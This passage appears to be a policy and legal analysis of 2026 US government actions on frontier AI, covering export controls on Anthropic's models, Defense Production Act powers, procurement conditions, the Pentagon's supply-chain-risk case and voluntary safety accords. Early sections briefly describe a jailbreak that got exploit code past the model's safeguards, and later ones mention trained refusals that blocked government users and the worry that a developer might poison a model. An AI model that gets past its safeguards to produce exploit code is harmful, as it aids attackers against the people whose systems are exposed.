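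On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

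Lutnick's final letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

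### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side, saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his view, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and the export order was a reluctant last resort. A senior official later blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness," according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

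Anthropic said the technique mainly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write such code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

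Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but the government has published no tests that contradict them. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. So this jailbreak probably added little to what attackers could already do.

Officials still had some reason to worry on the first evening. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards that someone had just bypassed. A temporary restriction while experts checked would have been easier to defend than an open-ended one based on evidence that Anthropic says the government gave it only verbally. The administration was also already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of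 AI, which made the administration's motives harder to trust.

### Weights, outputs and remote use

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the 2018 Act that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Both apply only if an item is exported, and whether Anthropic was exporting anything depends on which part of its service the government means.

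The government can most easily justify export controls on model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model, so sending them to a foreign company looks much like sending it software. In January 2025 Commerce imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models (JD Supra, 2025), but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Anthropic's customers never received the weights of Fable 5, because they used the model by sending requests to servers. A control on weights would mainly have affected foreign employees with access to them. Rozenshtein warns that restricting these employees could shut out some of the people needed to fix the safety problem.

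Dangerous outputs are a plausible target too. If a model gives a foreign customer useful instructions for building controlled hacking software, those instructions may be "technology," because they are information necessary for developing a controlled item. It shouldn't matter that a model wrote them instead of an engineer. But most answers are about ordinary subjects, and much of the security work in dispute was defensive. Commerce's rules on intrusion software exempt exchanges of technology for disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities. The government would therefore have to argue that it needed to block the whole service because Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The weaker models' success with the same tasks undermines that argument.

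The broadest theory is that using the running model is itself an export. Commerce had taken nearly the opposite position for years. In 2014 the bureau advised that a company exports no software when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it, and related opinions from 2009 and 2011 also favored cloud providers. Mayer Brown says all three opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote his letter.

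The government could reply that those opinions dealt with particular facts and older software. A frontier model can write new technical information on request, which makes it in some ways more like a consulting engineer than a spreadsheet. An engineer who emails controlled designs to a foreign client is exporting the designs, but the client's access to the engineer is not itself an export. The comparison therefore supports controlling a model's outputs more than controlling all use of it.

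Mayer Brown also doubts that a model as a whole counts as technology. Lutnick's letter did not identify the item that the models were supposedly necessary to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models," but that word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone used it for systems like these.

### Each legal ground had a gap

The emerging-technology section can support a worldwide license requirement, and it expressly lets Commerce impose interim controls by informing a particular person. But it applies to technologies officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment. Four House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Lieu, asked whether Commerce had followed the required steps (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026*).

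Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. His argument is strong for the military-intelligence regulation, which has no such process, but weaker for the emerging-technology section. However, the military-intelligence regulation applies to countries such as China and Russia, so it hardly explains why a Canadian accountant needed a license to use Fable 5.

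Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. Legion could respond that he had reserved the right to reimpose them. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the government can't end a lawsuit by changing course unless it shows that it won't resume the old conduct.

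### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would fill the largest gap in Lutnick's theory by adding "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can license and punish under the 2018 Act. The term would cover a foreign person's use of an item through the internet from somewhere other than the item's location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would apparently cover a Canadian in Boston using a model on a server in Virginia.

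The bill's sponsors were concerned about Chinese companies that can't buy the best American AI chips but can often rent time on them in other countries. But the House text applies to any item subject to the Act, and it doesn't require the user to be in China. It would probably allow controls on a running model if the model or its software is an item.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup still listed it in June. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate, and this one will expire at the end of the current Congress unless the Senate acts. The Senate's own version is narrower. According to Latham & Watkins, it refers to remote access for training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or abusive surveillance.

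The bill's supporters have weakened the legal case for the June order by explaining why they want the bill. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, states that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. Judges are rightly cautious about such evidence, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has. But together with the bureau's own opinions, the statement makes it hard to believe that remote use was always an export.

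Commerce nevertheless issued an interim rule in November 2026 restricting China's remote access to advanced computing power. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses the rule. It is easier to defend on security grounds than the June order because it concerns one rival country and applies to more than one company. Opponents could still argue that the statute does not cover remote access.

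Even if Congress passed the bill, it would only give Commerce the power to restrict foreign access. Officials would still have to decide which models to cover and why, and the bill contains no safety test to guide them.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The original law let presidents requisition property, control prices and wages, and settle labor disputes. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let those powers expire in 1953 and kept the parts on priority orders, financial help for producers, and general matters such as information gathering.

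A priority order under the Defense Production Act requires a company to accept the order and fill it before those of private customers. The Pentagon can place one with a steel mill, for example, if it needs steel for ships. In March 2020 President Trump used the Act to direct General Motors to put federal orders for ventilators first. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities.

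Under the Defense Production Act, a president could probably order a cloud company to run defense work before commercial work, and might be able to require a developer to provide computing time for government safety tests. It would be much harder to use the Act to stop a developer from selling a model to the public. The Act bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and the government can't otherwise meet its needs without severe disruption. The scarcity requirement would be hard to meet for a dangerous model, because the concern is that too many people might use it.

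### The 2023 reporting duty

The Act also lets the government demand information from companies, usually to find out whether American industry can supply what national defense requires. President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Each company had to describe its training plans, its protection of the model weights, and the results of any red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

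Commerce began collecting information in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. No court had ruled on the reporting duty by then.

Critics argued that Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial production, to regulate safety. An ordinary industrial survey might measure how many engines a factory can build in a year. Red-team tests might check whether a chatbot can help a terrorist, but the results reveal little about the company's capacity to supply the Army. The quarterly schedule also looked more like permanent supervision than a study of an industry.

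Commerce replied that the military can't depend on a model without knowing whether it is reliable or whether an enemy could steal it. Congress has also expanded the Act's definition of national defense over the years, as Levin (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, told a House subcommittee. The definition now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids that an AI-assisted attacker might target.

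The government had the better argument for requiring information about a model's security and reliability, especially if the armed forces use the model. Its argument was weaker for requiring information about tests for dangers unrelated to defense. A court might have upheld the whole duty because it required only reports, but that reasoning would not have supported an agency order to conduct tests or delay a release.

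The Act is also poorly suited to informing the public. Companies can ask the government to keep their submissions confidential, and officials may then release them only if withholding them would harm national defense. Refusing to provide information carries a criminal fine of at most $10,000, although executives could also face up to a year in prison.

### Whether the Act is in force now

Most of the Act is temporary, including the priority and information-gathering powers. A few sections are permanent, including the one that gives antitrust protection to approved voluntary agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave September 30, 2026, as the expiration date for most of the temporary sections.

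Congress then passed a stopgap spending law, signed on September 2, which funds the government through December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the Defense Production Act in its text of the measure, alongside extensions of other programs to December 11. The temporary powers therefore appear to be in force in early December 2026, but only for a few more days unless Congress extends them. The modernization bill would extend them for five years. A safety program that relied on the Act would depend on Congress renewing it at each deadline, which is one more reason to write a separate statute.

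### Emergency powers and informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute in the tariff case, is meant for foreign threats. Biden's 2023 order used it for one well-suited purpose, a plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024 but did not finish them.

The emergency act also exempts "information or informational materials," a category that includes books, films and news feeds in any format, so a president may not use the act to regulate their import or export. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block restrictions on TikTok, because its users were exchanging videos and other expressive material. A developer could argue that the exemption also covers a model that writes essays and answers questions.

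The government would have two replies. First, the exemption does not protect some information that is already under export control for security reasons. Second, the Treasury Department has long read the exemption to cover only material that exists at the time of the transaction, whereas a model writes its answer after the customer asks. If a court accepted this reading, an archive of old chatbot answers would have more protection than a new answer. This seemingly odd result follows from treating custom-made work as a service.

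The same exemption could affect ordinary export orders. The 2018 Act generally bars Commerce from controlling items that the emergency act exempts. A company challenging another order like Lutnick's could therefore rely on the exemption even if the president had declared no emergency. Its challenge would be more likely to succeed for ordinary text answers than for technical instructions for weapons or hacking tools.

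### Security limits are not safety standards

Export controls are a reasonable way to keep model weights from a foreign military or to suspend a specific transfer while officials investigate. They work quickly and courts rarely interfere, which helps if someone has found a serious jailbreak that attackers could copy within hours.

The same features make them a bad way to run a general safety system. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the June process was worse than an FDA for AI, because an approval statute would at least require public reasons and a chance to appeal. He is not endorsing an FDA for AI, as he writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, which generally opposes pre-approval. Anthropic, which supports a government power to block unsafe models, also complained that the process was not fair and transparent.

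Commerce could fix some of this without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests publishing technical criteria for dangerous models in a part of the control list meant for new technologies. Developers would know the rule in advance, and it would also apply to Anthropic's rivals. Kessler has shown little enthusiasm for more rules. He told the House hearing that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the June executive order's voluntary process for sharing models before release.

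But even a published export control would cover only foreign access. It could not require a developer to test for accidents or stop an American criminal from using the model. The June order cut off Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. Developers now have a strong reason to build systems that can make this distinction, so that they can keep serving American customers after another such order. If they succeed, the next order will be less disruptive, but it will also not stop American attackers.

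## Conditions attached to government purchasing

The federal government also buys AI models, and an agency can write safety conditions, such as a test, into the purchase contract. A regulator would need a statute to impose the same conditions. A developer that objects to the agency's terms can decline the sale.

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), steelmakers challenged the minimum wages that federal contractors had to pay. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to sue, because the government, like a private buyer, may choose its suppliers and set its terms of purchase. Congress has since added many rules about competition and fair treatment of bidders, but no company has a right to a federal contract.

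The conditions a government sets on its purchases can count as regulation. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court treated this policy as regulation because it aimed to punish lawbreakers and had little to do with getting good value. The Court ruled against the state because Congress had left that punishment to a federal board.

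### What a president can put in every contract

When presidents want the same condition in all federal contracts, they usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The Act lets a president set policies he considers necessary for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system.

In 1978 President Jimmy Carter wanted to slow inflation but had no power to control wages and prices across the economy. He instead told companies with federal contracts above $5 million to follow his wage and price guidelines. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). Judge J. Skelly Wright required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the order and economical purchasing. He found one because lower prices would save the government money, but he warned that the procurement statute did not give the president unlimited power.

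President Biden tested that warning in 2021, when he required federal contractors, which employ about a fifth of American workers, to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish their work sooner and at lower cost. Three appeals courts refused to let the government enforce the order against the states and companies before them. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the statute concerns how efficiently the government buys, not the health of contractors' workers. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order but withdrew its decision after Biden ended the mandate in 2023, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the mandate.

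A president could probably require tests of any AI model that runs on federal systems, because a buyer has an obvious interest in whether the product works safely. An order that made every contractor add a kill switch to the models it sells to the public would look much more like the contractor vaccine mandate. The government could argue that public disasters also cost it money, but that reasoning would justify almost any condition.

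Contract terms take less time to write than regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contract rules from its public comment requirement, although a separate statute requires comment on most major purchasing rules.

### Speech outside the contract

Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned an act of Congress that offered money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad only to groups that adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement as applied to American groups. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the program.

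A 2025 executive order from President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality." Because the order covers the models that agencies buy, the government can defend it as a description of the product. The government could not require a developer to drop its public support for AI regulation to win a contract.

Contractors also have some protection when they criticize officials. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a Kansas trash hauler proceed with his claim that the county had ended his contract because he criticized its board. Courts weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's practical needs as a customer, so a government has more freedom to end a contract to meet those needs than to punish a critic.

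### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

In the main test of this power over a frontier developer, the government wanted safety restrictions removed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target by itself.

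That fall the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if that business had nothing to do with defense.

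Hegseth signed a formal determination on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to a deal.

### Two laws against sabotage

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code, lets a defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems only if the danger is that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Congress wrote the law in 2010 because it worried about attacks through foreign-made technology.

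The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Any agency head can use it, and it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but can delay both for an urgent national security reason. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review these exclusions.

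Both laws require officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### The California judgment

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that section 3252 is about covert attacks, so a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary.

Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic presented uncontested evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that the department and its cloud providers test every new model before use, and that the department decides when to deploy it.

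She also found that the department had broken its own rules. The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to assess the risk, but Michael did it while negotiating the contract. Nobody had recorded which less intrusive measures the department considered. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin cited Hegseth's complaint about "a master class in arrogance" and Michael's reference to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which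 the government gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

The government asked for the more lenient test that applies when it acts as a customer. Judge Lin refused because a permanent ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies went far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test.

Lin held that, because there was no emergency, due process required the government to hear from Anthropic before labeling it a security risk and barring it from federal work. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no authority to tell agencies to stop using its products. Under the judgment, the Pentagon can still buy from other suppliers.

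### The D.C. Circuit's answer

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that these refusals had stopped government users more than once. A dispute about Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

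Anthropic argued that the statute requires bad intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" neutral dictionary meanings, so it considered Anthropic's conduct, not its motives. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the model and denies the customer that use. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

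Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He thought the department had satisfied due process by promptly giving its reasons and then letting the company contest them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the statute's meaning. She read it as covering "nefarious actors" who use deception, and she warned that the majority's definition would include any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. That definition could cover much ordinary software licensing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's words support a narrower reading than the dictionary does.

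The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made the best case for the government, arguing that a supplier able to withhold critical technology, or set conditions on it, creates a risk in wartime even if it intends no sabotage. Anthropic has no access to deployed models, but that addresses only part of the concern, because a refusal the company trained into Claude stays in the military's copy. Testing should find many such refusals but can't cover every situation in a war. The remaining risk is a reason to buy a different model, but it is less clear why it makes an openly disclosed limit a form of sabotage.

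### How much the differences explain

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Government actions reviewed | Ban across all agencies, ban on private dealings, Pentagon exclusion | Pentagon exclusion |
| Main reason for them | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
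| When notice was due | Before the exclusion | Promptly afterwards was enough |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, 2–1 |

Much of the disagreement about supply chain risk comes from the wording of the two statutes. A judge could reasonably decide that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under the older law but was still "any person" under the 2018 law, which also uses "manipulate," a broader word than the older law's "subvert." But both definitions include sabotage and malicious functions, and Henderson's dissent shows that a judge could have read the 2018 law much as Lin read the older one.

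The retaliation rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's ban on private dealings as well as the formal exclusion, so she had more government conduct to consider than Katsas did. Katsas described the speech more narrowly, as support for regulation, whereas Lin focused on Anthropic's criticism of the department. But both courts examined decisions that Hegseth made on the same day, and they disagreed about why he made them.

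There is good evidence for each view. Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum made the designation depend on the contract term, which supports Katsas. Lin thought Anthropic would have been designated even if it had accepted the term, because the government now claims to fear secret changes to the model whatever the contract allows. That is one of her weaker points, since Hegseth had offered to let the company avoid the designation by accepting the term. Her argument is much stronger for the wider bans, because Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using it.

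The due process rulings differ partly because the 2018 law expressly allows delayed notice in an emergency. The judges also saw the emergency differently. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit emphasized the country's active military conflict when it refused to suspend the exclusion in April. Anthropic replied that the department's wish to keep using Claude for six more months undercut its claim of an emergency. The government could answer that removing software quickly during a war is dangerous, but that doesn't explain why it couldn't hear from the company first.

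### Rehearing and the effect on contractors

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives a defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed Lin's March preliminary order, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. ruling.

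If the D.C. ruling stands, it will probably matter more than Lin's reading of section 3252. An agency could use the 2018 law instead, and any challenge would go to the court that has already read that law broadly. Lin's rulings on retaliation would still help a developer resist a wider ban.

Contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk explained in April. Even so, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether. A contractor may find it easier to use one model everywhere than to prove that Claude was never used on a military project.

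### Safety terms a buyer could set

The government already sets safety conditions through purchasing. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for its security clearance, and its models need approval for use on government cloud systems. Agencies could also ask developers to share the results of dangerous-capability tests, protect model weights, report incidents promptly, and give notice before replacing a model. These terms would be easy to defend because they concern a product the government relies on.

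The 2018 law could support a demand for better security too. If a developer guarded its weights so badly that a foreign spy could tamper with them, an agency could exclude its models. The exclusion should be lawful even on Henderson's reading, since the spy would have the bad intent. Excluding a developer for not publishing a safety plan would be harder, unless the agency could connect the missing plan to a risk of sabotage or manipulation.

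The D.C. Circuit's broad reading could also help an administration that wants more safety limits, but only in some cases. An agency might exclude a model whose developer insisted on the right to switch off the model's safety filters remotely. But a developer that declined to add a filter would not obviously be manipulating anything, so the agency would have to rely on its ordinary freedom to buy a different product.

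A purchasing condition, such as a required test, can improve a model for all customers if the agency buys the same model as the public. But developers can also make separate versions. Anthropic sells the military a dedicated line called Claude Gov, so a condition on that line might leave the commercial models unchanged.

The Anthropic dispute suggests that the money in federal contracts gives the government little leverage. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and Anthropic gave it up rather than drop two restrictions. The company estimated that the full set of bans would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mostly because other customers would leave. Much of that pressure came from Hegseth's ban on private dealings, for which the government admits it had no statutory authority. An agency that wanted contractors to boycott every developer with poor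 safety practices would also lack that authority.

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Such competition would help a buyer who wanted more testing, as long as at least one good developer agreed to it. It would not help with a developer that publishes its model's weights for free and seeks no federal contracts. Agencies could refuse to use the model, but everyone else could still download it.

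## Voluntary commitments, government pressure and antitrust law

Officials can also ask a developer to accept a safety condition without offering a contract or citing a statute. The Trump administration relied heavily on such requests in 2026. These requests need no new legislation, but a request can amount to an unlawful threat, and rivals that respond by agreeing with one another on terms can break antitrust law.

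### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models." Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

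Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners," not to the public. Just Security points out that the order has no criteria for choosing the partners and no limit on how long they can have exclusive access. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. It also gives nobody a right to sue, so a developer could not rely on it in court if officials took 60 days.

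The order's tests deal only with hacking, so the order would apparently not cover a model that was bad at hacking but good at designing pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary system has a gap whenever a major developer stays out, and that storing sensitive details about many models on federal systems would create a target for attackers.

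On August 4, leading AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework, which the administration decided not to publish. Nolan (2026) describes its reported contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither condition clearly. Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and their own employees would have limited access to the models during the review.

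The framework appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. This spares their developers a review, but some of these developers worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### OpenAI's limited release

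OpenAI had already changed a release at the government's request. On June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

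The center calls this licensing in practice. OpenAI submitted its model, officials decided who could use it first, and the public got access after the officials agreed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, also complained of a "de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan).

That description fits the GPT-5.6 release well but the wider industry less well, since no rule requires developers to wait for approval and open models seem to be outside the framework. Like Anthropic in June, OpenAI lacked the public criteria and right of appeal that usually come with a real license.

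### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document at the White House. It has two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

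- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the document, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

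Trump called the commitment "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment resembles the Illinois audit law but carries no fines. It also has no test that a model must pass, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still release a dangerous model if its board accepted the risk.

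### The case for voluntary arrangements

Speed is the best argument for a voluntary arrangement. The administration produced its framework about two months after the June order, while a typical federal rule takes four years. Companies can also revise a voluntary test when a better one appears, without another round of public comment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) considers the September document in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open.

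Voluntary commitments can also be a step toward law. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised President Biden that they would test new models for risks including biological and cyber threats, and they intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* counts those commitments among the building blocks of a national system. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei likewise told reporters that the September accord was only "a start." But Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

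Competition is the main weakness of voluntary commitments. Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to delay some research and development that it considered potentially dangerous. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to delay alone when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). This is consistent with the earlier example of two racing firms. Other pledges may still hold, such as those to allow outside audits, which cost far less than a long delay.

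### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may try to persuade a company, criticize it publicly and ask for its help, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats of punishment to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but it mentioned in the notices that it could recommend prosecution, and police visited distributors to ask what they had done about the books. One distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court ruled against the commission because distributors would not treat such notices as mere advice.

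The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the National Rifle Association's claim go forward. Lower courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Supreme Court treated these factors as useful guides, not a checklist. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from the suit, so the association did not receive damages.

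In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The platforms had often decided on their own to remove such posts, so the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure had caused their injuries or would cause more.

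If OpenAI had sued over GPT-5.6, it would have had less trouble proving causation, because Altman wrote that the request had changed the company's plans. Commerce also had obvious power over OpenAI, since it had just cut off a competitor's models. But there is no public evidence that an official threatened OpenAI, and the officials seem to have worried about hacking, not about any opinion the model expressed. A court would also first have had to accept that releasing a model is protected speech. On that evidence, OpenAI would probably have lost.

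A challenge to the framework as a whole would be somewhat stronger. In July, Kessler spoke about the tools Commerce could use against companies that ignore the voluntary process. That remark was general and named no company, but it is closer to the Rhode Island notices.

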